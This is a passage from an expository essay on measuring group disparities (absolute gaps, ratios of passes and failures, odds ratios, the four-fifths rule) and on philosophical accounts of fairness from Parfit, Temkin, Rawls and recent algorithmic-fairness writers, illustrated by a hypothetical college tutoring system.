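| A's pass rate divided by B's | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 53% |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.67 | 64% |
| B's failure rate divided by A's | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 70% |

The last column gives the pass rate that group B must exceed for the gap to shrink on each measure, assuming that group A reaches 80%. If group B ends up between 60% and 70%, the absolute gap shrinks but the ratio of failures grows. "Closing", "constant" and "widening" refer here to the gap in percentage points. When measured by the ratio of failures, the gap widens in all three results.

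### Why passes and failures disagree

If a and b are the two pass rates, the ratio of failures is

(1 − b) / (1 − a) = 1 + (a − b) / (1 − a)

The ratio of group B's failure rate to group A's is 1 plus the absolute gap divided by group A's failure rate. It was 1 + 20/40 = 1.5 before the system was introduced and 1 + 15/20 = 1.75 afterwards. The ratio rose because the gap shrank by a quarter while group A's failure rate shrank by half. When failure is rare, even a tiny gap can produce a large ratio. At pass rates of 99% and 98%, group B fails twice as often as group A, although the gap is only one percentage point.

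James Scanlan, a lawyer, has been writing about this pattern since 1987. He argues that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives the example of a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the advantaged group fail, about 13% of the disadvantaged group still fail. The ratio of the two groups' failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of their pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09.

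The example assumes that scores in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with averages half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) apart. If the groups are equally large, members of the disadvantaged group outnumber the others by about 1.1 to 1 among people who score at the disadvantaged group's average, by 1.9 to 1 one standard deviation lower, and by 3.1 to 1 two standard deviations lower. Lowering the pass mark helps the people just below it first, so those who still fail have lower scores, and the disadvantaged group makes up a larger share of them.

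The pattern is a tendency and has exceptions. At 80% and 75%, for example, the college would have a smaller gap on all four measures.

The choice of ratio has affected public policy. Scanlan describes how US officials urged schools to suspend fewer students, partly to reduce racial disparities, and then judged the schools by the ratio of suspension rates. Suspensions fell in California, Maryland, Los Angeles and Denver, and the relative differences grew. In federal figures from 2014, Black preschoolers were 4.4 times as likely as white preschoolers to have several suspensions, compared with 3.0 times for students from kindergarten through high school. But the preschool rates were 0.67% for Black children and 0.15% for white children, against 6.72% and 2.23% for the older students.

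### Is there one right measure?

Scanlan's strongest example is four hypothetical employers whose hiring rates all come from the same two bell curves, with means half a standard deviation apart.

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Ratio of hiring rates | Ratio of rejection rates | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 9.0% | 2.22 | 1.14 | 11.0 points |
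| B | 40.0% | 22.6% | 1.77 | 1.29 | 17.4 points |
| C | 70.0% | 51.0% | 1.37 | 1.63 | 19.0 points |
| D | 80.0% | 63.4% | 1.26 | 1.83 | 16.6 points |

Employer A looks the most biased by hiring rates, D by rejection rates and C by the absolute gap. The odds ratio, which isn't in the table, ranks A as the most biased and C as the least. Scanlan considers it absurd to call one employer more biased in selecting people and another more biased in rejecting them, since every selection decision is also a rejection decision. In his view the data can reflect only one reality, which he estimates by working back from the two rates to the distance between the underlying curves. That distance is half a standard deviation for all four employers, which makes them equally biased by this measure.

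In 2005 the US National Center for Health Statistics published a monograph that cited Scanlan and showed the same reversal in health data. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The relative difference between the groups fell for having a mammogram but rose for not having one. The centre recommended that researchers measure every disparity by the adverse outcome, for consistency. Scanlan replied that this only replaces one flawed measure with another, and would make many disparities that had appeared to shrink appear to grow.

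Other responses were mixed. The sociologist Felix Elwert, in *Misreading Racial Disparities*, called the observation "clever and unjustly ignored". Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital declined Scanlan's request to withdraw a guide to measuring disparities, describing the dispute as a difference of scientific opinion.

There is also a more philosophical disagreement about whether a single right measure exists. Sam Harper and colleagues argued in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Disparities* (2010) that choosing a measure of inequality already involves a judgement about what matters, and that researchers should be open about it. On their view, a relative and an absolute measure can both be valid even when one shows a gap narrowing and the other shows it widening. Scanlan rejects this, and adds that such discussions overlook the second relative difference.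 Whenever the absolute gap and one ratio disagree, the other ratio must agree with the absolute gap, as the ratio of passes does in the college's case.

I think Scanlan is right about causes and Harper and colleagues are right about consequences. An investigator may want to know whether an employer's past decisions were biased, and the amount of bias in those decisions can't depend on whether we compare selection rates or rejection rates. A dean may instead want to know how many students leave without a degree. The absolute gap answers that question directly, unlike the distance between two hypothetical curves.

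That distance also depends on an assumption about the shape of the curves, as Scanlan acknowledges. The college's rates of 60% and 40% imply that the groups are 0.51 standard deviations apart, and 80% and 65% imply 0.46. If group B had reached 63.5% instead of 65%, the distance would still have shrunk slightly, but the odds ratio would have grown from 2.25 to 2.30. The odds ratio stays constant under a uniform shift if scores follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. We can't tell from pass rates alone which curve is correct.

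The distance is still useful as a check. If the system had raised every student's score by the same amount and brought group A to 80%, group B would have reached about 63%, and the absolute gap would have fallen to 17 points. A uniform improvement would therefore account for about three of the five points by which the gap closed. Only the other two are evidence that the system did more for group B.

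By 2014 health researchers increasingly recognised that they should report both absolute and relative differences. Scanlan cites a 2012 *BMJ* review by Nicholas King and colleagues as an example. This is good advice, but the relative differences need to include both the ratio of the rates of having an outcome and the ratio of the rates of not having it. A 2013 World Health Organization handbook compared countries by the share of births with a skilled attendant present. According to Scanlan, its conclusions about which countries were most unequal would have been starkly different if it had compared the share of births without one.

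### Moving the pass mark

Absolute gaps have a similar weakness. Suppose test scores in groups A and B follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart, and better teaching raises every student's score by half a standard deviation. The distance between the groups doesn't change. Here is what happens with three pass marks, measured in standard deviations from group A's original average.

| Pass mark | A and B before | A and B after | Absolute gap | Ratio of failures, B to A |
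|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% and 69.1% | 93.3% and 84.1% | 15.0 → 9.2 points | 1.94 → 2.37 |
| 0 | 50.0% and 30.9% | 69.1% and 50.0% | 19.1 → 19.1 points | 1.38 → 1.62 |
| +1 | 15.9% and 6.7% | 30.9% and 15.9% | 9.2 → 15.0 points | 1.11 → 1.22 |

The same teaching narrows the gap in pass rates between groups A and B when the test is easy, leaves it unchanged when the test is middling, and widens it when the test is hard. A pass rate changes only when students cross the pass mark, so each group's gain depends on how many of its students were just below it. On the easy test, most of group A had already passed, so few were left to cross the mark. On the hard test, group A had more students within reach of the mark than group B.

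When a US school system began to require hepatitis B vaccination, the absolute gap between white and Black students' vaccination rates grew in one grade and shrank in another. Scanlan cites a 2008 study in which the rate among fifth graders rose from 8% to 46% for white students and from 3% to 33% for Black students, so the gap grew from 5 points to 13. Among ninth graders, who started with higher rates, it rose from 46% to 89% for white students and from 32% to 84% for Black students, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 5. Scanlan's estimate of the underlying distance between the groups fell in both grades.

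Schools faced this problem under No Child Left Behind, a US law that made each state choose a "proficient" score and report the share of students in each group who reached it. In *The problem with "proficiency"*, Andrew Ho (2008) argued that these percentages are a poor guide to trends in scores and gaps because they depend on where the state sets the cut-off. He also objected to the incentive they create, since a school gets credit for moving a student just over the line but none for helping one who remains far below it. An algorithm that selects students for tutoring by how many extra passes they would yield would likewise favour those just below the line.

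Looking at the whole distribution of scores, or at least at several cut-offs, avoids this problem. Seeing all three rows of the table makes it clear that the groups moved up together.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known ratio test in the United States is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages that group whether or not the employer intended it.

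The rule concerns employment and doesn't apply to tutoring, but the college's figures show how it works. Before the system, group B's pass rate is 67% of group A's, below the 80% line. The closing gap raises this ratio to 81%, and the constant gap raises it only to 75%. Levelling down to pass rates of 45% and 40% gives the highest ratio, 89%. The result also depends on whether people count acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 99% of one group and 80% of another passes, although it rejects the second group 20 times as often. An employer that accepts 10% and 7% fails, although the rates differ by only three points.

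The Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* points out that looser lending criteria tend to reduce the relative difference in approval rates between groups. They also tend to increase the relative difference in rejection rates. A lender that approves more people from every group can therefore look fairer or less fair depending on which ratio its regulator uses.

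The guidelines are now losing official support. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and the government's personnel office removed references to them from its rules on July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC aimed to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not issued a final rule at the time of writing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

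Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't by itself make disparate impact lawful. The law firm Ogletree notes that the EEOC's agenda is a statement of intent and doesn't change existing law, and DLA Piper's *US federal* updates advise employers to keep monitoring adverse impact. The four-fifths rule has always been a rule of thumb, and employers can still use it as one.

### What a group average hides

Some gaps close because the measure has a maximum. Suppose group A averages 90 out of 100 on a test and group B averages 60, and everyone then learns enough to score 20 points higher on a test with no maximum. Group A can average at most 100 on this test, so the measured gap falls from 30 points to about 20 even though both groups learned the same amount. Scanlan mentions a remark by an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that once vaccination rates reach 95%, there is little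 room left for disparities. That is true of absolute gaps, but the agency's own statistics centre had found its largest Black-white healthcare disparity in the share of people without a regular source of care, even though 93.5% of Black people and 96.9% of white people had one.

Higher marks for students who already pass raise a group's average but not its pass rate. Suppose the 250 extra students who pass in group B and the 200 in group A each gain 10 marks. If the 600 students in group A who were already passing also gain 5 marks each, group A's average rises by 5 marks and group B's by 2.5. The gap in pass rates closes by 5 percentage points, while the gap in average marks widens by 2.5 marks.

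Averages can also hide losses. Suppose everyone in group A scores 70 and everyone in group B scores 50. A new system raises all of group A to 75, while half of group B rises to 85 and the other half falls to 45. Both averages go up, and the gap between them narrows from 20 marks to 10, but half of the disadvantaged group is worse off.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, offer a way to detect this. They borrow inequality indices from economics, which summarise how unequally a benefit is spread across individuals. If bᵢ is the benefit to person i, μ the average benefit and n the number of people, one of these indices is

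I = (1 / 2n) × Σ (bᵢ/μ − 1)²

The index is zero when everyone gets the same benefit. It is the sum of a between-group part, calculated as if each person received their group's average, and a within-group part. In the example with equally large groups, the between-group part falls from 0.014 to 0.003, but the within-group part rises from zero to 0.020, so total inequality rises from 0.014 to 0.023.

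Speicher and colleagues applied their indices to the predictions of existing fairness methods. Those methods removed unfairness between groups, but that was sometimes only a small part of total unfairness. They could also increase unfairness within groups, and in some cases total unfairness was higher than with ordinary training. The experiments measured the benefits of predictions rather than what later happened to people. Like a simple gap, such an index doesn't show levels, so it can't replace the pass rates.

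It often helps to divide a group further. Suppose group B has 600 full-time students, 300 of whom passed before the system was introduced, and 400 part-time students, 100 of whom passed. If all 250 extra passes go to full-time students, their pass rate rises from 50% to 92%, while the part-time students stay at 25%. Group B's overall pass rate still rises from 40% to 65%. An evaluator who compared only groups A and B would report a closing gap and miss a much larger one widening inside group B.

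### Before saying that a gap has closed

An evaluator should first report each group's rates before and after the change, and the number of people in each group. Readers can calculate every measure in this section's first table from those figures, but they can't tell from a ratio alone whether failure is common or rare. The evaluator should also choose the main measure before seeing the results and explain the choice, because it's easy to pick whichever measure gives the more welcome answer once the results are known.

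At the college, failures fell from 400 to 200 in group A and from 600 to 350 in group B. The absolute gap narrowed from 20 percentage points to 15, but group B's students went from 1.5 to 1.75 times as likely to fail as group A's. An honest report should include all of these figures, along with average marks, results at more than one pass mark, and the share of students who already had the top score. It should also show how the weakest students in each group did, and whether any large subgroup gained nothing or lost ground.

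Chance matters too, especially for changes in gaps. Suppose the figures come from two successive years with 1,000 different students per group each year, and treat each year's students as a random sample. The 95% confidence interval for the five-point narrowing then runs from a widening of about 1 point to a narrowing of about 11. The college could be confident that pass rates had risen in both groups, because gains of 20 and 25 points are far too large to put down to chance, but it would need more data before saying that the gap had narrowed.

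## Is it unfair for the advantaged group to gain too?

Suppose more years of data convince the college that the gap has narrowed, with pass rates of 80% in group A and 65% in group B. A student representative still objects that much of the benefit went to the group that was already ahead. Whether this is a complaint about fairness depends on what is wrong with inequality. Some philosophers object to the gap itself, while others object only to how low group B's pass rate is and would object just as much if group A did not exist.

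### Equality as one value among several

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates these two positions. He calls people telic egalitarians if they think it bad in itself that some are worse off than others. Almost anyone can object to the effects of inequality, such as envy or the power it gives some people over others. To set those effects aside, Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other. In one version, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200. In another, everyone is at 140. The unequal version has the higher average, and its inequality affects no one, so people who think it worse because of the inequality must think that inequality is bad in itself.

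Someone who cared only about equality would rank levelling down first. Parfit thinks most people who value equality are pluralists, who also think it better when people are better off. Most pluralists would prefer a world with half the people at 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150, but would not prefer one with half at 101 and half at 200. They have no formula for combining the two values, so they have to use their judgement in cases between these extremes.

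Among pluralists, Temkin gives the most developed defence, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He objects to inequality because he thinks it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. His view therefore applies to the college only if group B's lower pass rate is undeserved, for instance because its students went to weaker schools. He also holds that 2,000 and 1,000 are more unequal than 20 and 10, although the ratio is the same, which is a reason to compare pass rates by their difference rather than their ratio.

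On that measure, a pluralist can welcome the closing gap without reservation, because the gap falls from 20 points to 15 and 450 more students pass. When the gap stays constant, equality is unchanged and 400 more students pass. The two values conflict only in the widening case, where 300 more students pass but the gap grows by 10 points.

Pluralists disagree about cases like this. Strong egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, think that more inequality can make an outcome worse overall even if it is worse for nobody, so they could prefer 60% and 40% to 80% and 50%. Moderates think the benefits always outweigh the inequality when nobody loses. They can still care about equality because, as Parfit points out, when nobody loses, inequality can grow a lot only if some people gain a lot. Moderates can also reject a change that makes someone worse off. For example, a moderate could accept pass rates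 of 80% and 50% but reject 95% and 35%, which would give the college the same 1,300 passes but lower one group's rate from 40% to 35%.

### The levelling-down objection

Group A's gain looks different if the college could have had 65% in both groups. Compared with that, the closing gap has 150 more passes, all in group A, and 15 points more inequality. A telic egalitarian has to say that 65% and 65% would be better in one respect, although it would be better for nobody. Critics think this is absurd. Their argument has six steps:

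1. Suppose inequality is bad in itself.
2. Then removing it makes things better in at least one respect, however it happens.
3. If group A's pass rate fell from 80% to 65% and group B's stayed at 65%, the inequality would be gone.
4. The change would be worse for 150 students and better for nobody.
5. Nothing can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody in any respect, and nothing can be worse in any respect if it is worse for nobody.
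6. So the change would not be better in any respect, and inequality is not bad in itself.

Pluralists already agree that failing 150 students for the sake of equality would be wrong, but this does not answer the critics, who claim that it would not be good in any way. They say the same of a natural disaster that wiped out the extra wealth of the rich and helped nobody. Parfit (2012) later stressed that moderates face the objection too, because a moral theory can be implausible in what it counts as a reason even when its overall verdicts are sensible. Hausman (2014) describes an egalitarian principle that applies only to improvements in well-being, which excludes levelling down from the discussion, but he concedes that this does not answer the objections to the more general principle.

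Temkin attacks the fifth step, which he calls "the Slogan". He thinks people find it obvious only because they haven't noticed what else it rules out. If saints fared well in the afterlife and murderers fared badly, a change could make everybody better off but put the murderers above the saints. Many people would say that this change was worse in one respect, even though it was worse for nobody. Similarly, a generation could either have children now and use up its resources, or conserve them and have children a few years later. The children born later would be different people, so those born now can't complain that waiting would have been better for them. Using up the resources is then worse for nobody, but most people think it is the worse policy.

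The economist and philosopher John Broome objects to the first example that the change is bad for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints might be perfectly happy and know nothing about the murderers. He also considers a case with only murderers, who all fare as well as saints should. The injustice there can't be bad for any saints, and it is hardly bad for the murderers. Broome sees no injustice in that case, because he thinks desert only determines how people should fare relative to each other. Temkin thinks it also sets absolute limits, since a punishment can be too harsh for the crime regardless of what other criminals receive.

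*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) defends the fifth step and disputes Temkin's claim that it conflicts with values such as freedom, rights and virtue. Parfit was less sure of the step. He didn't believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but he doubted that the idea could be rejected just because their suffering would be good for nobody. He concluded that the levelling-down objection has great force but isn't decisive, and that the fifth step is weaker than the objection it is meant to support. If he is right, the objection rests mainly on how people react to the cases. Temkin accepts the consequence that most people find hardest to believe, which is that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are. He would not blind anybody, though, and he holds that equality is only one of the things that matter.

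Another way out is deontic egalitarianism, Parfit's term for the view that inequality is unjust when it results from how people act but isn't bad in itself. Deontic egalitarians can hold that worse-off people have a claim to be raised up, but no claim that others be brought down. Group B's students would then have no complaint about the 200 extra passes in group A unless those passes came at their expense. A deontic egalitarian might instead think that the college isn't responsible for the gap it inherited and only has to share out its own help equally. That view favours equal gains, so the college would have to explain why group B gained 25 points and group A only 20.

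The levelling-down objection is about changes that improve equality but make people worse off. It therefore has little bearing on the closing gap when the baseline is the pass rates before the system, because people end up better off than they were, and both Temkin and his critics could support that.

### Priority for people who are worse off

Many people who call themselves egalitarians may really hold what Parfit calls the priority view, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares being badly off to being at a high altitude, where people would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone badly off matters more because of how badly off that person is, and would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

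Parfit gives no formula, but a simple way to express the idea is to add the square roots of the two pass rates. Square roots grow ever more slowly, so each extra point counts for less the higher a group's pass rate already is. For the pass rates before the system, the score is √60 + √40, or 14.07.

| Result | Gap | Passes out of 2,000 | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system (60/40) | 20 points | 1,000 | 14.07 |
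| Closing gap (80/65) | 15 points | 1,450 | 17.01 |
| Constant gap (80/60) | 20 points | 1,400 | 16.69 |
| Widening gap (80/50) | 30 points | 1,300 | 16.02 |
| Levelling down (45/40) | 5 points | 850 | 13.03 |

All three rising tides score higher than the baseline, and levelling down scores lower. In the closing gap, group A's gain of 20 points adds 1.20 to the score, and group B's gain of 25 points adds 1.74. Prioritarians thus count group A's gain as good, though each point matters slightly less than a point for group B. They would have no reason to prefer 65% for both groups to 80% for group A and 65% for group B.

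People who hold the priority view could still want the college to spend its next hour of tutoring on group B. If each group's rate is valued by its square root, a percentage point for group B is worth about 1.1 points for group A when group A's rate is 80% and group B's is 65%. Anyone who thinks group B should get more weight can use a function that flattens faster, since the priority view doesn't determine how fast it should flatten.

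The priority view avoids the levelling-down objection, but Temkin, developing an argument by Ingmar Persson, argues that this gives it little advantage over egalitarianism. Prioritarians think that a benefit to a badly off person improves the world more than an equal benefit to someone well off. Since the two benefits are equal, the badly off person doesn't gain any more than the well-off person would, so the extra value isn't value for anyone. If prioritarians accept this, they can't dismiss equality merely because it may benefit nobody.

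A more practical difficulty is that prioritarians give priority to people, while the table uses group averages. The 200 students in group A who now pass were all going to fail, so as far as this course goes, they were as badly off as the 250 in group B. If passing were all that mattered, every new pass would count the same, and the priority score would be the number of passes. Counting passes gives the same order in the table as the square-root score, but the two can differ. Pass rates of 65% and 64% have a higher square-root score than 80% and 50% (16.06 against 16.02), although 10 fewer students pass.

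Group A was ahead on average, but these 200 students were not, so the representative's complaint that the benefit went to students who were already ahead is wrong about them. The complaint would be fairer if the system had raised the marks of students who were already passing.

Group membership can still matter to a prioritarian as evidence. Parfit notes that Rawls and many others give priority to people who are worse off over their lives as a whole. On that view, helping a student matters more if the student also has little money and no family to fall back on. If more of group B's students are in that position, passes in group B matter more on average. But a poor student in group A would have a stronger claim than a rich one in group B, and the college would do better to look at the students' circumstances than at their group.

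### Having enough

Sufficientarians think that what matters is whether people have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the best-known case for this view, and Hertweck, Heitz and Loi retell one of his examples in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. A college that spread its tutoring so thinly that it helped none of the students at risk would be making a similar mistake.

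In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) accepts the levelling-down objection but also objects to the priority view, because it gives extra weight to people who are worse off even when they are already doing very well. In a later exchange with Temkin, Crisp (2003) imagines an impartial spectator whose compassion responds only to just claims. This spectator would feel no special concern for a student with a mark of 85 just because another student has 95. Temkin (2003) disagrees in *Equality, priority or what?*, arguing against replacing equality or priority with sufficiency or compassion.

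If a pass counts as enough, a sufficientarian can count the students who fail. Before the system, 1,000 failed. That number falls to 550 with the closing gap, 600 with the constant gap and 700 with the widening gap, but rises to 1,150 with levelling down. Group A's gain is as welcome as group B's, since the students who gained in both groups had been below the line. But the widening gap's pass rates of 80% and 50% leave as many failures as 65% in both groups would, so counting failures doesn't explain why anyone would mind that group B has 500 of the 700.

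Much depends on what mark counts as enough. A bare pass may not be enough to get a job or a place on the next course. If the mark were 70, the college would have to count again, and the order of the results could change.

### Reich's appeal to Rawls

In his Educational Technology Debate post, Reich wrote that a widening gap is still good "from a John Rawls framework" because everyone is better off than before. Rawls defended some inequalities that benefit everyone, but he didn't judge them by whether people are better off than before.

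The relevant part of his theory is the difference principle, which Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, states in terms of people's expectations, or prospects in life. The better prospects of well-placed people are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. To apply the principle, we compare the possible arrangements and choose the one in which the worst-off position is as good as it can be. Rawls does describe everyone as gaining from a starting point, but that point is an imaginary state of equality, not the status quo, and he says that how well off people would be there plays "no essential role" in applying the principle. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, likewise measures mutual advantage from an equal division.

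Suppose the college can spend its budget on a small scheme in which strong students tutor others, a larger scheme of the same kind, or software for everybody. The tutors learn by teaching, so up to a point both groups gain together.

| Option | Group A passes | Group B passes | Verdict in Rawls's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tutoring scheme | 65% | 52% | Just throughout, but not the best |
| Large tutoring scheme | 72% | 58% | Perfectly just |
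| Software for everybody | 80% | 50% | Unjust |

All three options are better for both groups than 60% and 40%. In the small scheme, group A's gains help group B, but further gains of the same kind would help it more. The large scheme does as much for group B as the college can. With the software, group A's advantage is excessive because reducing it would raise group B's pass rate. Rawls considers this a worse fault, other things equal, than stopping short of the best scheme. Reich's remark would be right if 50% were the most that group B could reach under any option, but we can't tell that from a list of gains since last year.

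The principle also has to deal with gains that don't affect the worst-off. Rawls usually assumes close-knitness, which means that any change in one group's prospects also changes every other group's. Mandle (2014), in *Chain connection*, explains that the other groups need not all gain or all lose. Rawls sometimes adds chain connection, which means that if a benefit to the top group also helps the bottom group, it helps everyone in between. At a college with a third group that started at 50%, a scheme that raised both A and B would then raise this group too. Rawls's theory doesn't depend on either assumption, but if both hold, everybody benefits when the worst-off do as well as possible.

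The first assumption can easily be false for software. Once the college has a working program for group B, letting group A use it may cost almost nothing and leave group B's results unchanged. Group A's result might be 60% without the program and 80% with it, while group B's is 50% either way. Parfit found three answers to this kind of case in Rawls's book. According to one passage, equality is better unless both people gain. According to a diagram, the two results are equally good. Another passage implies that the result with the extra gain is better. Parfit thought this last answer was Rawls's real view. It fits what Rawls calls the lexical difference principle, which requires making the worst-off group as well off as possible, then the next group, and so on up to the best-off.

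Rawls doubted that the lexical version would be needed. He thought that if the better-off could gain a lot, there would surely be some way to help the worse-off too. This is plausible for a whole society, which can tax the gains and spend the money on the worse-off. A college can't take five percentage points from one group's pass rate and give them to another, though it may be able to move staff or charge fees.

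There are two more reasons to be careful with Reich's remark. First, Rawls meant the difference principle for society's main political and economic institutions, not for testing every single transaction. A program that looks bad alone may be acceptable if other institutions make up for it, and the reverse is also true. Second, Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. Under fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever class they come from, and Rawls wrote that schools should be designed to even out class barriers. If the students in groups A and B are equally able and motivated, and differ only in family income, then widening the gap from 20 points to 30 moves away from this prior principle. Narrowing the gap moves towards it but still leaves a difference of 15 points.

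### Is fairness always a comparison?

Prioritarians and sufficientarians can say that group A's gain is good without comparing the two groups. Critics could reply that this doesn't address fairness. Kizilcec and Lee treat fairness as comparative by definition, so whether an algorithm is fair depends on how some people or groups fare relative to others. If that is correct, an argument that considers only how well off people are in absolute terms can show that the algorithm is beneficial but not that it is fair.

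According to Broome, comparative fairness requires that people's claims to a good be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to a good when it is owed to them. Suppose every student who would otherwise fail has an equally strong claim to help. The college flags 75% of these students in each group, so it distributes tutoring fairly.

The answer changes if students who would otherwise fail have a claim to help that works. In the closing-gap case, the system gets 50% of these students through the course in group A (200 of 400) but only 42% in group B (250 of 600). Group B's share is 33% in the constant-gap case and 17% in the widening-gap case. To match group A's 50%, the system would have to get 300 of these students in group B through the course, raising the group's pass rate to 70%. On this account, the representative has a point even about the closing gap, but the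 complaint should be that group B gained too little rather than that group A gained.

Broome accepts that, on his account, nobody is treated unfairly if nobody's claim is satisfied at all, because everyone's claims are then satisfied equally. The college could therefore be perfectly fair by leaving the system switched off. Broome doesn't recommend this kind of choice, because he thinks satisfying claims matters separately from fairness. Someone who holds this view could consider the 450 extra passes a great improvement, consider their distribution between the groups slightly unfair, and still support the system.

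Other complaints about algorithms involve no comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* starts from Joel Feinberg's distinction, which is that what a person is due only sometimes depends on how others fare. A student may object that the system is inaccurate, that nobody can explain its decision, or that a human should have made the decision. The 150 students in group B whom the system missed might have such a complaint even if it had missed as large a share of group A. A student who failed because the college taught the course badly to everyone might also have one.

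Some philosophers prefer to call these complaints matters of justice and to keep "fairness" for comparisons. The encyclopedia treats this as a dispute about words, which it is for most purposes, but it affects how people answer when asked whether a shared gain is fair. People who use the word only for comparisons can say that raising both groups by 20 points is good but no fairer, because the gap is unchanged. Those who use it more widely can call the change fairer because the college has started to give both groups the teaching it owed them. The two sides could still agree about what the college should do.

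### Individuals, groups and algorithms

Hertweck and colleagues (2024) think that much writing on algorithmic fairness misapplies theories of distributive justice. Most of these theories are about individuals, while most fairness measures compare groups. They treat Rawls as an exception because he compares representative members of social positions. They propose two separate tests. A designer first chooses an ideal distribution among individuals and checks how far the results fall short of it. Since no real system reaches the ideal, the designer then checks whether the shortfalls affect one group more than another, a disparity they call structural injustice.

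One of their examples shows how a system can pass one test and fail the other. All of a teacher's students deserve a B, but the teacher gives a C to every member of one small group. Because the group is small, the marks are nearly equal overall, but the teacher is still biased against it. A bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin has the opposite problem. Applicants who deserve the same treatment get different results, but neither group is at a disadvantage.

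They also warn against simply replacing "individual" with "group" in a theory. Suppose 95% of one group is just above the level needed to survive and 5% is far below it, while 95% of another group is just below it and 5% is far above. The first group's average can fall below that level and the second group's above it, so a designer who checked only the averages would worry about the wrong group. Maximising the average of the worst-off group can similarly overlook the worst-off people if their group does well on average. This is a fair criticism of the square-root scores above and of any use of minimax that considers only group pass rates.

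The college can apply the two tests by treating a 100% pass rate as the ideal. With the closing gap, the share of students who pass rises from 50% to 72.5% and the difference between the groups' shortfalls drops from 20 points to 15, which is an improvement on both tests. With the widening gap, the share who pass rises to 65%, but the difference grows to 30 points. Hertweck and colleagues describe choosing between the tests when they conflict as a moral decision, and suggest that designers state how much weight they give to each. They acknowledge that one fairness criterion can produce several metrics. The choice of metric matters even for the closing gap, which widens when measured by the ratio of failure rates.

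Separating the tests doesn't prevent levelling down. If the second test demands equal shortfalls, a designer can still meet it by failing more students in group A. The paper considers replacing equal shortfalls with the minimum rates from *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, which every group must reach. It leaves open whether structural injustice consists in unequal harm or in too much harm to any group. Someone who thinks it consists in too much harm has no objection to group A's gain, and may not object to a widening gap either, provided that group B is above the minimum.

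Most of the other recent work the encyclopedia describes is about predictions. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argued in 2025 that fairness requires decision makers to care equally about each group, and that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is evidence that they don't. The college's system wrongly flags 120 students and misses 100 in group A, a ratio of 1.2. In group B it wrongly flags 80 and misses 150, a ratio of about 0.5. A wrong flag only means tutoring that a student didn't need, so the more common error is unnecessary help in group A and missed help in group B. Yet the system has the same error rates for both groups, and the ratios differ only because more of group B's students were going to fail. Deborah Hellman had made this point in 2020 and concluded that unequal ratios suggest unfairness without proving it. Like the parity measures,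 these ratios don't show whether the gap between the groups is closing or widening.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone also write about accuracy, but their argument is closer to the question about group A's gain. They argued in 2023 that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for the advantaged group. Like Rawls, they compare a system with what was possible rather than with what came before. If we apply their idea to pass rates, the closing gap would be unfair if the college could have raised group B above 65% without unreasonably harming group A. Group A's 20-point gain would not by itself make it unfair.

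## When does the advantaged group's gain cost the disadvantaged group something?

Lazar and Stone's test depends on what else a system's designers could have done. For the college, that depends largely on money. When a tutor spends an hour with a student in group A, no student in group B gets that hour, so a policy can raise group B's pass rate and still leave it lower than it could have been.

### Two ways to spend the same budget

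Suppose the college can adopt only one of two policies. The broad policy offers tutoring to everyone above the same risk threshold and produces 80% for group A and 65% for group B, as before. The targeted policy moves some of the tutors' hours to group B and produces 70% in both groups. Both policies improve on 60% for group A and 40% for group B, but neither policy is better than the other for both groups.

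| | Broad policy | Targeted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A passes | 80% | 70% |
| Group B passes | 65% | 70% |
| Extra passes, out of 2,000 students | 450 | 400 |
| Square-root priority score | 17.01 | 16.73 |
| Lowest group pass rate | 65% | 70% |
| Gap | 15 points | 0 points |

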